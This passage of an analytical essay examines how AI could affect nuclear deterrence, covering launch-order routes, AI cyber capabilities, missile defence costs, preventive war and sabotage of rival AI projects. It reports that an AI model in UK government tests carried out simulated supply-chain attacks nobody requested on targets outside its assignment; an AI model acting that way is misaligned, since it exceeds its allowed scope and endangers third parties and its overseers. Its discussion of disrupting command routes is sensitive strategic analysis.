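An undetected submarine deters an attacker only if its crew will fire and its warheads will reach their targets. Without finding the submarine, an enemy could still try to cut off its orders or shoot down its missiles. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think both would be extremely hard. Pimpale agrees that an outright hack of a launch system is unlikely, but he expects AI to find flaws that could confuse or delay such a system. He relies on interceptors in orbit to stop the missiles that survive.

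### How a launch order reaches the crews

To order retaliation, an American president identifies himself with a code. A command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and sends it by several routes, including cables, satellites and radio. Crews check the message against codes they already hold, and at least two people must agree that it is genuine before anyone can fire.

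The routes have different weaknesses. A nuclear explosion can cut a cable or disturb the upper atmosphere, which some radio signals need, and an anti-satellite weapon can destroy a relay in orbit. The US Navy therefore has relay aircraft that can take over if the ground centres are destroyed. They can send a launch command directly to silo missiles. To reach submarines, they trail a wire about eight kilometres long as an aerial for very-low-frequency radio, which is slow but sufficient for a short launch message. At 20 kilohertz, the signal loses almost two-thirds of its strength in every 1.8 metres of seawater, so a deep submarine has to float its own aerial near the surface.

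Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, and that the curvature of the earth hides airborne command posts from distant radars. But the aircraft are safe only after takeoff. The United States kept a command post in the air day and night from 1961 to 1990, but its aircraft now spend much of their time on the ground, where a surprise attack could destroy them.

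A government can also arrange for its forces to retaliate without a new order. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. Each new British prime minister writes four identical "letters of last resort", one for each missile submarine. The commander opens the letter only after a series of checks suggests that an attack has destroyed the British state. The letter may reportedly tell him to retaliate, to hold back, to use his own judgement or to place the submarine under an ally's command.

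British submarine crews need no code from London to fire, so cutting their communications with London would not prevent them from firing. American submarine crews have needed a code from outside the submarine since the late 1990s. The American rule guards better against an unauthorised launch, but it gives an enemy more reason to attack the communications.

### Breaking into the command system

Generous and colleagues write that AI might create nuclear threats, including new ways to disrupt command and control. In 2026 AI became much better at breaking into computers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, and that no earlier model had done so.

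On 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety rules, a model is at that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction. The classification is OpenAI's own judgement. The company allows only a small group of testers to use the model's full cyber abilities.

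The institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model carried out a simulated supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a supplier's software or equipment, and is one of the few ways into a network with no internet connection. The result suggests that a government using such a model only for spying might discover that the model had also tampered with a rival's nuclear network without being told to.

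A military command system is a much harder target than the 32-step network, where no defenders were watching and the model faced no penalty for failed attempts that would have set off an alarm. An invented example shows how much detection can matter. Suppose a launch order can travel by five routes that share no software, and an AI has a 30 per cent chance of breaking into each one per attempt. With one attempt at each, it would get into all five about one time in 400. With ten attempts at each, its chance of getting into all five would be 87 per cent. If each failed attempt also carried a 20 per cent chance of being discovered and shut out of that route, the chance would fall to about 15 per cent.

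An intruder in all five routes would still have to silence them at the right moment. Winter-Levy pointed out that the attacker would probably need to keep its access for a long time, and that discovery could provoke the war it was preparing for. The defenders might also replace the equipment in the meantime. Some of the equipment is so old or simple that it is hard to break into. One American nuclear message system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, and it would be hard to insert a program through a radio receiver that accepts only short coded messages.

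Isolating a computer network is not enough to keep intruders out. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, reached an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection, probably on memory sticks. By 2010 it had ruined about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. But Stuxnet took months to damage one plant whose equipment its makers had studied closely, and most of the centrifuges survived. An attacker trying to block retaliation would need nearly every route to retaliation to fail within the same few minutes.

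A single fault can nevertheless cut off contact with many weapons. In October 2010, launch officers in Wyoming lost contact with 50 silo missiles, a ninth of the American silo force, for most of an hour because of a faulty circuit card. Officials said that an aircraft could still have launched them. This backup uses separate equipment so that one fault does not disable both.

AI can help defenders too. They can give a model the full design of their own system and fix the flaws it finds, while an attacker has to work from whatever its spies have collected. Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

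The evidence so far supports Pimpale's modest claim about delay much better than it would a claim of complete silence. Delay would do the most harm to silo missiles, which might have only minutes to escape an attack. A submarine at sea can wait days until somebody restores one of the routes.

Doubt about a command system can be dangerous even if the system works. Suppose technicians find foreign software on one command computer during a crisis. They cannot tell at once whether a rival put it there for spying or for sabotage, or how many other machines contain it. Their leader might respond by giving more officers the authority to launch, switching on an automatic system such as Perimeter, or deciding to fire on the first warning. Each of these responses makes an accidental war more likely.

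### Hitting a warhead in space

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines whether the United States could stop one North Korean intercontinental missile, or ten fired in quick succession. It leaves out the much larger Russian and Chinese forces. It concludes that even against the North Korean missiles, American defences have little capability and will probably remain weak for 15 years. Defenders can try to stop a missile in any of three phases of its flight.

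| Phase | Duration | What helps the defence | What hinders it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the engines burn | 3–5 minutes | The flame is bright, and the missile has usually not released its warheads | Interceptors must be close by and fire almost at once |
| Midcourse, coasting through space | 20–30 minutes | There may be time for more than one attempt | Light decoys follow the same path as the warhead |
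| Terminal, back in the atmosphere | Under a minute | Air slows down light decoys | Each site can protect only a small area |

The United States now relies on midcourse interception, with 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each carries a kill vehicle that steers itself into the warhead and destroys it by collision. The American Physical Society counts 11 hits in 20 tests since 1999, and the tests were easier than a war would be. Only two of them used targets that flew as far as an intercontinental missile. In every successful test, the planners chose a time when the sun would light up the target against a dark background. When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor in advance with which object to look for.

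Planners would fire four or five interceptors at each target to make up for failures. If each had a 55 per cent chance of a hit, as in the tests, and the chances were independent, four would destroy the target 96 per cent of the time. But the failures would not be independent if the same decoy drew all four interceptors away from the target.

Decoys work well in space because there is no air to slow them down. A balloon coated with aluminium travels along the same path as a warhead hundreds of times heavier. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon, so that the defenders see a group of similar balloons and must shoot at all of them. If the defenders fired four interceptors at each object, the 44 American interceptors could engage 11 objects, so a single missile carrying one warhead and ten convincing balloons would use them all up.

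The attacker could also blind the main American tracking radars with a one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up. The explosion would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and the radars could not follow warheads in or behind it.

### Why so few orbiting interceptors are in position

Boost-phase interception avoids most of these decoys, but an interceptor based on land, at sea or on an aircraft would typically have to launch within about 500 kilometres of the point where it hits the missile. It could not reach missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China in time, so planners want to put interceptors in orbit.

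A satellite in low orbit circles the earth about every 90 minutes, so it cannot stay above a launch site. In the American Physical Society's calculation, an interceptor in orbit can reach a slow-burning missile up to about 1,000 kilometres away before the missile's engines stop. A circle of that radius covers less than 1 per cent of the area the satellites fly over. On average, three or four of 400 interceptors would therefore be in range, but because their spacing is uneven, about 400 are needed to guarantee that at least one always is.

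| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds, compared with 289 for the Hwasong-15. This leaves an interceptor about 120 seconds to reach it instead of 220. An interceptor can therefore cover only about half the distance and a quarter of the area, so the defence needs four times as many interceptors. The interceptor numbers are minimums, because they assume every interceptor works and leave Alaska and the northern cities undefended.

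Ten missiles require ten times as many interceptors as one only if they are launched close together. If launches are at least 200 seconds apart, new interceptors move into range and the defence can deal with the missiles one at a time. This supports Pimpale's argument, since a force with damaged communications might fire only one or two missiles at a time after a first strike. But a submarine can fire many missiles from one place in quick succession. In 1991 the Soviet submarine Novomoskovsk launched all 16 of its missiles in 224 seconds. At 400 interceptors per missile, the lowest rate in the table, stopping them all would take roughly 6,000 interceptors.

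The official cost estimates reflect the same geometry. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system broadly like the one President Trump has ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in orbit account for $743 billion of this, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. The budget office assumed 7,800 interceptors, enough to engage ten missiles at once with two shots at each. The defence would thus use about 20 interceptors, or one in 390, while the rest were out of reach.

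Each interceptor satellite would cost about 22 million dollars and last only about five years, because the thin air at that height gradually drags it down. The United States would need about 30,000 of them over the 20 years. Cheaper rockets would barely reduce the total cost, since the budget office already assumes a very low launch price and launches make up less than 5 per cent of the total. The estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. A year earlier, the same office had put the cost of orbiting interceptors at between 161 and 542 billion dollars, according to SpaceWar.

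### What a leaky defence lets through

Suppose that 50 warheads survive a first strike and fly towards American cities. A defence that stops 90 per cent of them lets five through. The table, which also uses invented values, shows how good the defence would have to be to stop them all.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
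| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

The table assumes that the defence stops or misses each warhead independently of the others. A defence could also stop 90 per cent on average if it had a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 50 warheads and a 10 per cent chance of stopping none, because the enemy might have found a decoy that fooled it. By the earlier thresholds, a calm government would not attack with either defence. A frightened one might attack with the second, at a 10 per cent risk that all 50 warheads would arrive.

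Brodie's point about London, that four bombs out of 101 would have been too many if they had been atomic, still applies to modern defences. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, and about half of them failed on their own. The American Physical Society cites an estimate that Israel and its partners intercepted 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. About ten hit their targets, which included two air bases, and did little damage. Israel could fairly call this a success, but ten nuclear warheads on its cities would have destroyed the country. Interception was also easier because Iran had given advance warning and its missiles flew at less than half the speed of an intercontinental warhead.

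### What AI would change

AI could help the defence tell warheads from decoys. A decoy balloon may cool or wobble differently from a warhead, and a program that combined data from many sensors might detect a difference that people miss. But if the attacker makes the two look the same to every sensor, even a perfect program could not tell them apart. Rivals would probably also hide their best decoys until a war.

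Coordinating interceptors is a more promising use of AI. Software could assign hundreds of them to targets within seconds, so that they did not all chase the same one. It could also fire them without waiting for a person to decide. Against a single Hwasong-18, removing the 30 seconds allowed for that decision reduces the number of interceptors needed from 3,600 to 1,600. Automatic firing could therefore save more money than any other use of AI, but it would also be the most dangerous, because interceptors aimed at a North Korean missile would often fly over China, and the software might have mistaken a satellite launch for an attack.

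Cheaper production would help the defence, but engaging another missile would cost far more than adding one. The budget office's figures imply a cost of about $74 billion for each missile that the orbiting interceptors could engage at once, while the American Physical Society puts the cost of one more missile at about $20 million. Even if AI cut the interceptors' cost a hundredfold and left the missile's unchanged, the cost-exchange ratio would still be about 37 to one against the defence. This comparison is harsh on the defence because the same interceptors could also engage missiles launched later or from elsewhere, but it still suggests that Pimpale's plan requires a rival that cannot fire many missiles together.

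Better software would not keep a satellite above a launch site or make a rival's missile engines burn longer. A rival could also avoid the interceptors. Winter-Levy mentioned nuclear torpedoes, underwater drones released near ports and bombs that agents had already smuggled into the attacker's country. An attacker with a perfect shield against ballistic missiles would still have to find and stop these.

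### Golden Dome in late 2026

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome: A Scientific Assessment*, American governments used to intend their missile defences for small attacks from states such as North Korea and rely on deterrence against Russia and China. In January 2025, Trump ordered plans for a missile defence, now called Golden Dome, against all of these states. The 2026 US defence strategy mentions finding ways to "cost-effectively defeat large missile barrages".

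The programme's first stage is much more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said in September that it would give priority to defending against attacks by "rogue" states and against decapitation, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. He intends to complete this stage by 2028, mainly by connecting existing systems, and to finish a second stage using new technology by 2035, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A defence that protected the president and the command centres would make American retaliation more certain. Russia and China may still see it as the start of a larger defence, since the same sensors and interceptors could later protect cities.

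Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at 185 billion dollars over ten years. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that he told lawmakers outside groups reach much higher figures by multiplying the cost of an old system. Nobody outside can check his explanation, because the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on its plans. His figure and the budget office's 1.2 trillion dollars also cover different periods and probably different systems. Guetlein's may be realistic for a limited defence, but the budget office found that Russia or China could overwhelm even the system it priced with the weapons they already have.

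The orbital interceptors do not exist yet. Twelve companies are competing for 3.2 billion dollars in prizes and passed a first round of ground tests by August, though not all had to demonstrate the same things. Flight tests should begin in 2027, and ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* puts the first attempt to destroy a missile in flight in 2029. The government could start buying interceptors in 2030. *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome* reports that Guetlein insists they are physically possible. Few critics deny this, and their main objection is that too many interceptors would be needed.

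Golden Dome's funding is less certain than its timetable implies. Trump asked Congress for an additional $18 billion for 2027, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that the bill to provide it was unlikely to pass. In November the programme's deputy director said that work was continuing with funds the government had already committed (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) reports a former official's warning that the programme's high price, party disputes and its close association with Trump could end it when he leaves office.

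### How Russia and China are responding

In a joint statement in May 2025, before it was clear whether Golden Dome would work, Russia and China called it deeply destabilising. For years Russia has been developing weapons to get past American defences. These include Sarmat, a large missile that can carry many warheads and decoys, and glide vehicles, which steer through the upper atmosphere, making their paths harder to predict than those of ordinary warheads. In October 2025 President Putin announced successful tests of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and of the Poseidon torpedo, though outsiders cannot confirm how well either performed.

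China is working on decoys, radar jammers, manoeuvring warheads and missiles with several warheads, according to a US Defense Department assessment cited by the American Physical Society. In 2021 China reportedly put into orbit a glide vehicle that could approach the United States from a direction few American radars cover. James Miller, a former Pentagon official, warned in 2019 that plans for hundreds of extra interceptors would cause China's arsenal to "grow substantially". It has since done so, though probably for other reasons as well.

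China worries that an American missile defence could stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. To use invented numbers, a defence that was useless against 500 missiles might look capable of stopping most of 20. China can respond by building more missiles, adding decoys or preparing to shoot down the interceptors as they pass overhead. The American Physical Society argues that a missile defence gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, but that rivals react to it immediately. The United States could therefore face larger arsenals for years before it had a defence that worked, and those arsenals would require a better defence.

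### Tests that would settle the question

For missile defence, the most useful evidence would be a series of tests in which an independent team designed the decoys and chose the launch time without telling the defenders. The defence would have to stop ten or more missiles at once repeatedly, because a single success could be luck. The orbital test planned for 2029 will be much easier if it involves one missile launched at a time the crews know in advance. The price of the first production interceptors after 2030 would show whether AI had reduced costs by close to the factor Pimpale expects.

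Command systems are harder to judge from outside. A government could let a team with the best available AI attack a full copy of its own network, with defenders on duty and every backup running, and see whether any order still got through. If the team regularly blocked every route within the same few minutes, Winter-Levy and Lalwani would be wrong about one of the main safeguards they cite. The government would keep such a result secret, but it would probably react in visible ways, such as buying more relay aircraft, returning to older radio equipment or giving submarine commanders more authority to fire on their own.

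## Whether the weaker side would have time, and whether either side would strike early

A breakthrough against submarines or missiles would endanger a nuclear state only until it repaired the weakness. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union took more than a decade to protect its submarines, and its silo-based missiles kept deterring the United States in the meantime. How long a state would have against an enemy with better AI depends on how fast the enemy could turn software into working weapons and whether either government would act before the repair was complete.

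### Two clocks

Nuclear forces change slowly. If the first Columbia-class submarine arrives on schedule in 2031, the US Navy will have taken 11 years to build it, and Generous and colleagues write that even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade. They say defence planning has relied on a country being able to change its own weapons about as fast as science gives its enemies new options. They expect AI to make these two rates diverge.

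One of their examples is FourCastNet, an AI weather model whose developers report that it runs 45,000 times as fast as conventional simulation. Computers had been doubling in speed about every 18 months, so faster machines alone would not have produced the same gain until about 2045. Weapons designers use similarly complex simulations. But faster simulation shortens only the design stage, not the work of welding a hull or launching a satellite.

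AI systems have also begun to do research themselves. Generous and colleagues cite Sakana AI's program The AI Scientist, which produced a paper on its own and had it accepted by a workshop, and they expect such systems to become much more powerful soon. However, if people still have to wait for experiments and check the results, a whole project speeds up far less than its automated parts, as Amdahl's law implies.

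Weapons take longer still because they have to be built. Suppose a missile defence needs six years of research and four years of construction. If AI makes the research ten times as fast but does not speed up construction, the total falls from 10 years to 4.6. The rival would get about as much warning as before, because it could not see the research in either case and could still watch the four years of construction.

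Some advances don't require building anything. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States might suddenly become much better at analysing intelligence it already collects, and that other states might not know this had happened. They would almost certainly notice a new missile defence, though, or large numbers of sensors in the ocean.

A simple sum shows how much this matters. Let B be the time the attacker needs to build a system, d the time that passes after building starts before the rival notices, and A the time the rival needs to respond. The rival is then vulnerable for about

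d + A − B.

If the result is negative, the rival is ready before the system works. The values in the table are illustrative.

| Attacker's advance and rival's response | Building time (B) | Delay before rival notices (d) | Response time (A) | Period of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbiting interceptors, countered with more warheads | 4 years | 6 months | 2 years | None, with 18 months to spare |
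| Orbiting interceptors, countered with a new submarine | 4 years | 6 months | 11 years | 7.5 years |
| Software that finds launchers in existing images, countered by moving them more often | 1 month | 1 year | 3 months | 14 months |

The software is dangerous even though the countermeasure takes only three months, because the rival does not know it needs one. A state can reduce this danger by moving its launchers unpredictably before it has any evidence that an enemy can find them.

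### Quick countermeasures and their costs

A state that cannot wait for a new submarine has faster options. The times in the table are rough and vary widely between countries.

| Measure | Time needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send launchers and submarines out of their bases | Hours to days | Wears out crews and vehicles, and may look like preparation for an attack |
| Raise the alert level | Minutes to days | Leaves less time to recognise a false alarm |
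| Let lower-ranking commanders order a launch | Days | Gives more people the power to start a war by mistake |
| Build decoys | Weeks to months | Makes it harder to verify any later limit on launchers |
| Put more warheads on each missile | Months to years | Makes each missile a more valuable target |

Since New START expired, no treaty has prevented Russia or the United States from adding warheads. Adding warheads to missiles is a good answer to missile defence but a poor one to a threat against silos. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. It uses two warheads to destroy one if the missile inside carries a single warhead, but two to destroy three if the missile carries three, so it gains more by striking first. Extra warheads on a submarine at sea do not create this problem as long as the submarine stays hidden.

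Winter-Levy is fairly confident that such measures would preserve retaliation, but he told 80,000 Hours that they amount to a nuclear arms race, with all its expense and hostility. They also make accidents more likely. For example, a launcher that drives faster to avoid satellites is more likely to crash.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a desperate state could build a huge bomb designed to spread radioactive material so widely that it could explode at home and still harm the enemy. No interceptor could stop such a weapon, but it would also kill the people it was supposed to protect, so an enemy might doubt that the state would use it.

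### Whether a leader would use a temporary advantage

Preventive war is an attack on a rival that is not yet ready to fight, launched out of fear that the rival will be stronger later. The earlier formula for a frightened government also applies to a leader whose advantage is about to disappear. Here q is the chance that the rival, once it has caught up, will one day inflict a disaster of the same size, rather than the chance that the enemy will strike first. With a gain of 5 and a loss of 100, as before, a leader who puts q at 5 per cent would attack only if the chance of retaliation was below about 10 per cent. That limit rises to 33 per cent if q is 30 per cent, and to 81 per cent if q is 80 per cent.

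The case for preventive war therefore depends mainly on the claim that a later disaster is likely. Such claims are hard to test and have often been wrong. Waiting also allows time for the rival's government to change, the two sides to negotiate, or the leader to find better defences. The formula leaves out these possibilities.

Governments may also differ in how much loss they will accept. In a reply to a reader, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a leader who cares less about civilians needs a smaller advantage before attacking. Automation could make this worse, because a state whose factories run without workers depends less on its people. This is speculation, but it points to a weakness in any argument that assumes all leaders fear the loss of a city equally.

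### The American monopoly and preventive war

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949, and several prominent people wanted it to use that advantage. General Leslie Groves wrote in January 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist for much of his life, urged the Western powers to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He later acknowledged that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

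The government did not attack. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this was because American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, did not want another war and did not want the world to see them as the aggressor. President Harry Truman said publicly in September 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

This restraint is less impressive than it appears, because the United States could not have won quickly. Its stockpile was still too small to force a surrender, as the Harmon committee's findings implied, and the Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. American leaders also did not know how little time they had. As late as July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first bomb in mid-1953, but the test came in August 1949.

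The early 1950s are a better test. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had little more than 100 and few ways to deliver them to American cities. American officials knew that this advantage would shrink. In September 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower wrote privately that his government might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. In 1954 he publicly rejected preventive war, and his government also rejected it in its formal policy.

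In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite Russell's proposal and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme as evidence that fear of a rising rival can make leaders consider attacks they once thought unthinkable. In both cases, however, the government did not attack.

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. No state has yet attacked a nuclear-armed rival to disarm it, which suggests that even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is a strong deterrent.

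The American case shows that a government can have a large temporary advantage, know that it will shrink, and still decline to use it. But no American president was ever assured of avoiding serious retaliation, so the case is not evidence of what a government would do if it trusted AI to prevent it. A leader who believed he could completely disarm a nuclear state might see it more as Israel saw Iraq in 1981, when it bombed Iraq's reactor, than as the United States saw the Soviet Union in 1953.

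### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If the weaker side expects its nuclear forces to lose their value within a few years, it has a reason to act while they still work. The least violent option is to steal its rival's best AI model, which could let it catch up at once if it had the chips and skill to use the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would stop the best-equipped state spies.

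Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, expect sabotage instead. They argue that a rival's project to build superintelligence threatens other states whether or not the rival can control the system. With control, the rival might gain a "strategic monopoly" that overturns the nuclear balance, and without it, everybody is in danger. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project, and they probably can, so no state should dare to start one. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and believe it already exists between the leading AI powers.

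A saboteur could secretly corrupt a model's training, launch an open cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside. They oppose an American crash programme like the Manhattan Project because satellites would easily spot the site and China would respond.

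The comparison with mutually assured destruction is useful, but the two conditions differ in important ways.

| Issue | Mutually assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Satellites detect a missile launch within minutes | Satellites can see a large data centre but not what its chips are computing |
| Threshold | A nuclear attack is usually unmistakable | Nobody has agreed how much AI progress is too much |
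| Attribution | The path of a missile shows where it came from | A failed training run might be sabotage or an ordinary fault |
| Survivable retaliation | Submarines and launchers can survive a first strike | A secret way into a network stops working when the owner repairs the flaw |

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise some of these difficulties. They say that defining thresholds and watching rival projects will need constant attention and have no purely technical solution. They also warn that cyberattacks made with AI may be harder to trace, which would complicate any response and increase the risk of escalation between great powers.

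The deepest difference between nuclear deterrence and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is timing. A nuclear state retaliates after an attack, so it can wait until it is sure, but a state that wants to sabotage a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds, when it can only guess how close the rival is. MAIM is therefore closer to deterrence by denial than to Brodie's deterrence by punishment. This makes the threat easier to believe, because the saboteur gains something by carrying it out, but having to act on a guess also makes mistakes more likely.

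Consider a state that thinks there is a chance m that its rival's project will end in domination, which it counts as a loss of 80. Sabotage has a chance s of stopping the project and a chance e of starting a war that costs 100. Sabotage pays when

s × m × 80 > e × 100.

| Method | Chance of success (s) | Chance of war (e) | Benefit if m is 30% | Benefit if m is 60% | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
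| Secret cyberattack | 50% | 2% | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| Missile strike on the data centre | 90% | 30% | 21.6 | 43.2 | 30 |

With these invented values, the cyberattack is worthwhile in both cases, but the missile strike is worthwhile only for the more frightened state. If the owner secures its data centres against hackers and spies, a moderately worried rival will do nothing, but a very frightened one may fire missiles.

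Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this objection. Companies may use AI to find and fix flaws so quickly that secret sabotage becomes infeasible, leaving only the threat of missiles. A government might also fire at the wrong data centre because its rival had hidden the real project. They add that serious, precisely aimed cyberattacks have been rare even in wars between states with strong cyber forces.

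They also doubt that sabotage could stop AI permanently. Better algorithms and chips do not depend on any single large data centre, and developers might eventually not need such centres at all. The point at which AI becomes dangerous would keep moving, whereas a nuclear explosion remains the same kind of event over the decades. Finally, MAIM works only if governments already believe that superintelligence is dangerous or decisive, because a leader who does not believe this will not expect anyone to risk a war to prevent it.

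However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject the idea. A delay could give governments time to negotiate and researchers time to make AI safer. An unrestrained race would also increase the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say whether such a race would be more dangerous than MAIM. They think sabotage deserves most consideration if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close.

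### The "suicide region"

A mathematical model gives a much bleaker account of the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, begins with a nuclear standoff. Let V be the value of a successful first strike, π its chance of success, I its cost and D the damage from retaliation. If waiting means peace, which the model counts as 0, a state should strike only when V is greater than

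(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

This is the earlier inequality for a calm government with the cost of the attack added, since 1 − π is the chance of retaliation. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 80 per cent, the prize must be worth more than about 26. Doubling D to 200 raises that threshold to about 51. Greater destruction makes a first strike less attractive, as Brodie argued.

In Tan's AGI race, π is the chance that the system does what its makers intend, and D is the damage if it does not. The damage falls on both states, whichever of them deploys the system. A state that waits gets nothing if its rival succeeds and suffers D if its rival fails. The possible disaster is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when the state compares deploying with waiting. It should deploy when V is greater than

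I/π.

With the same numbers, the threshold is only 1.25, however large D is. But a state can expect to come out ahead only if the prize is worth more than 26. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where a state deploys a system it expects to leave it worse off. The region grows with the size of the possible disaster.

A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. Suppose it believes its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Deploying first would reduce the expected damage by 10, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even if the system had no other value.

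The nuclear and AGI formulas differ mainly in what they assume about the rival. The nuclear formula assumes that a state that waits gets peace, while the AGI formula assumes that its rival will deploy anyway. D would also cancel out for a nuclear state that expected waiting to bring the same risk of destruction as attacking, which is the most extreme form of Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. If both AI powers could rely on each other to wait, D would matter again and neither would deploy until the prize was worth more than 26.

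Tan says that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached that more hopeful result in 2025. They found that two states could reliably restrain themselves when the expected harm from unsafe AGI was greater than the advantage of being first. He replies that they modelled the choice before a race begins, whereas he models the choice when the rival is already speeding ahead. Both models can be right, in which case it matters a great deal which one describes the present.

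Tan also assumes that the winner dominates completely, so the loser has nothing equivalent to a second strike. His conclusion depends on this assumption less than one might expect. If the loser kept a quarter of the prize, the threshold for deployment would rise only from 1.25 to 2.5, while the winner would need a prize of 35 to break even. With these numbers, the suicide region disappears only when the loser gets about 49 per cent of the prize.

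The assumption matters more because it rules out resistance. A loser with working nuclear weapons or capable saboteurs could threaten harm that falls only on the state that deploys. An expected harm of 30 would raise the threshold from 1.25 to about 39, so no state would race for a prize worth 20. MAIM amounts to a claim that such a threat already exists. The prize may also be smaller than assumed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country might need to be many stages ahead of its rival to gain decisive superiority, and that a one-stage lead might bring only modest advantages.

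### Agreements that could buy time

The most familiar way to protect the weaker side's deterrent would be to limit missile defences, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did for 30 years. A new treaty could cap the number of orbiting interceptors, which other states could count from the ground. Sensors would be harder to limit, because a radar satellite used to look for launchers can also map floods, and nobody can see from outside how good its software is. States could instead promise not to hunt for missile submarines in certain waters, an idea arms controllers discussed during the Cold War.

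Governments could also limit AI itself. In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a small security processor. The processor could report what the chip had been doing or block forbidden kinds of training. States that did not trust each other could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock unless the two processors agreed.

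Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises that such chips might support. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, the leading state would agree not to get too far ahead, for example by accepting a limit on the computing power used for training or by sharing its best models. Under a sovereignty guarantee, it could keep its lead but would promise not to develop anything that undermined another state's nuclear deterrent.

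Inspectors could check limits on computing power fairly easily, but better algorithms would still let a state do more with the same chips. Inspectors checking promises about deterrents could look for known threats such as missile defences, but to rule out unknown ones they would eventually have to monitor a country's entire research system.

Cheating on a small scale would also be hard to catch. If inspectors took apart one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. The system might still give rivals time to respond. If chips accepted new rules only with the approval of several states, a government that wanted to break out would have to start making unrestricted chips.

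Tan expects inspection to calm both sides while neither is close to AGI. But if inspectors reported late in the race that one state was about to succeed, the other might rush out an unsafe system of its own. He therefore wants to combine inspection with a treaty that shares the benefits of AGI, so that losing the race is less frightening.

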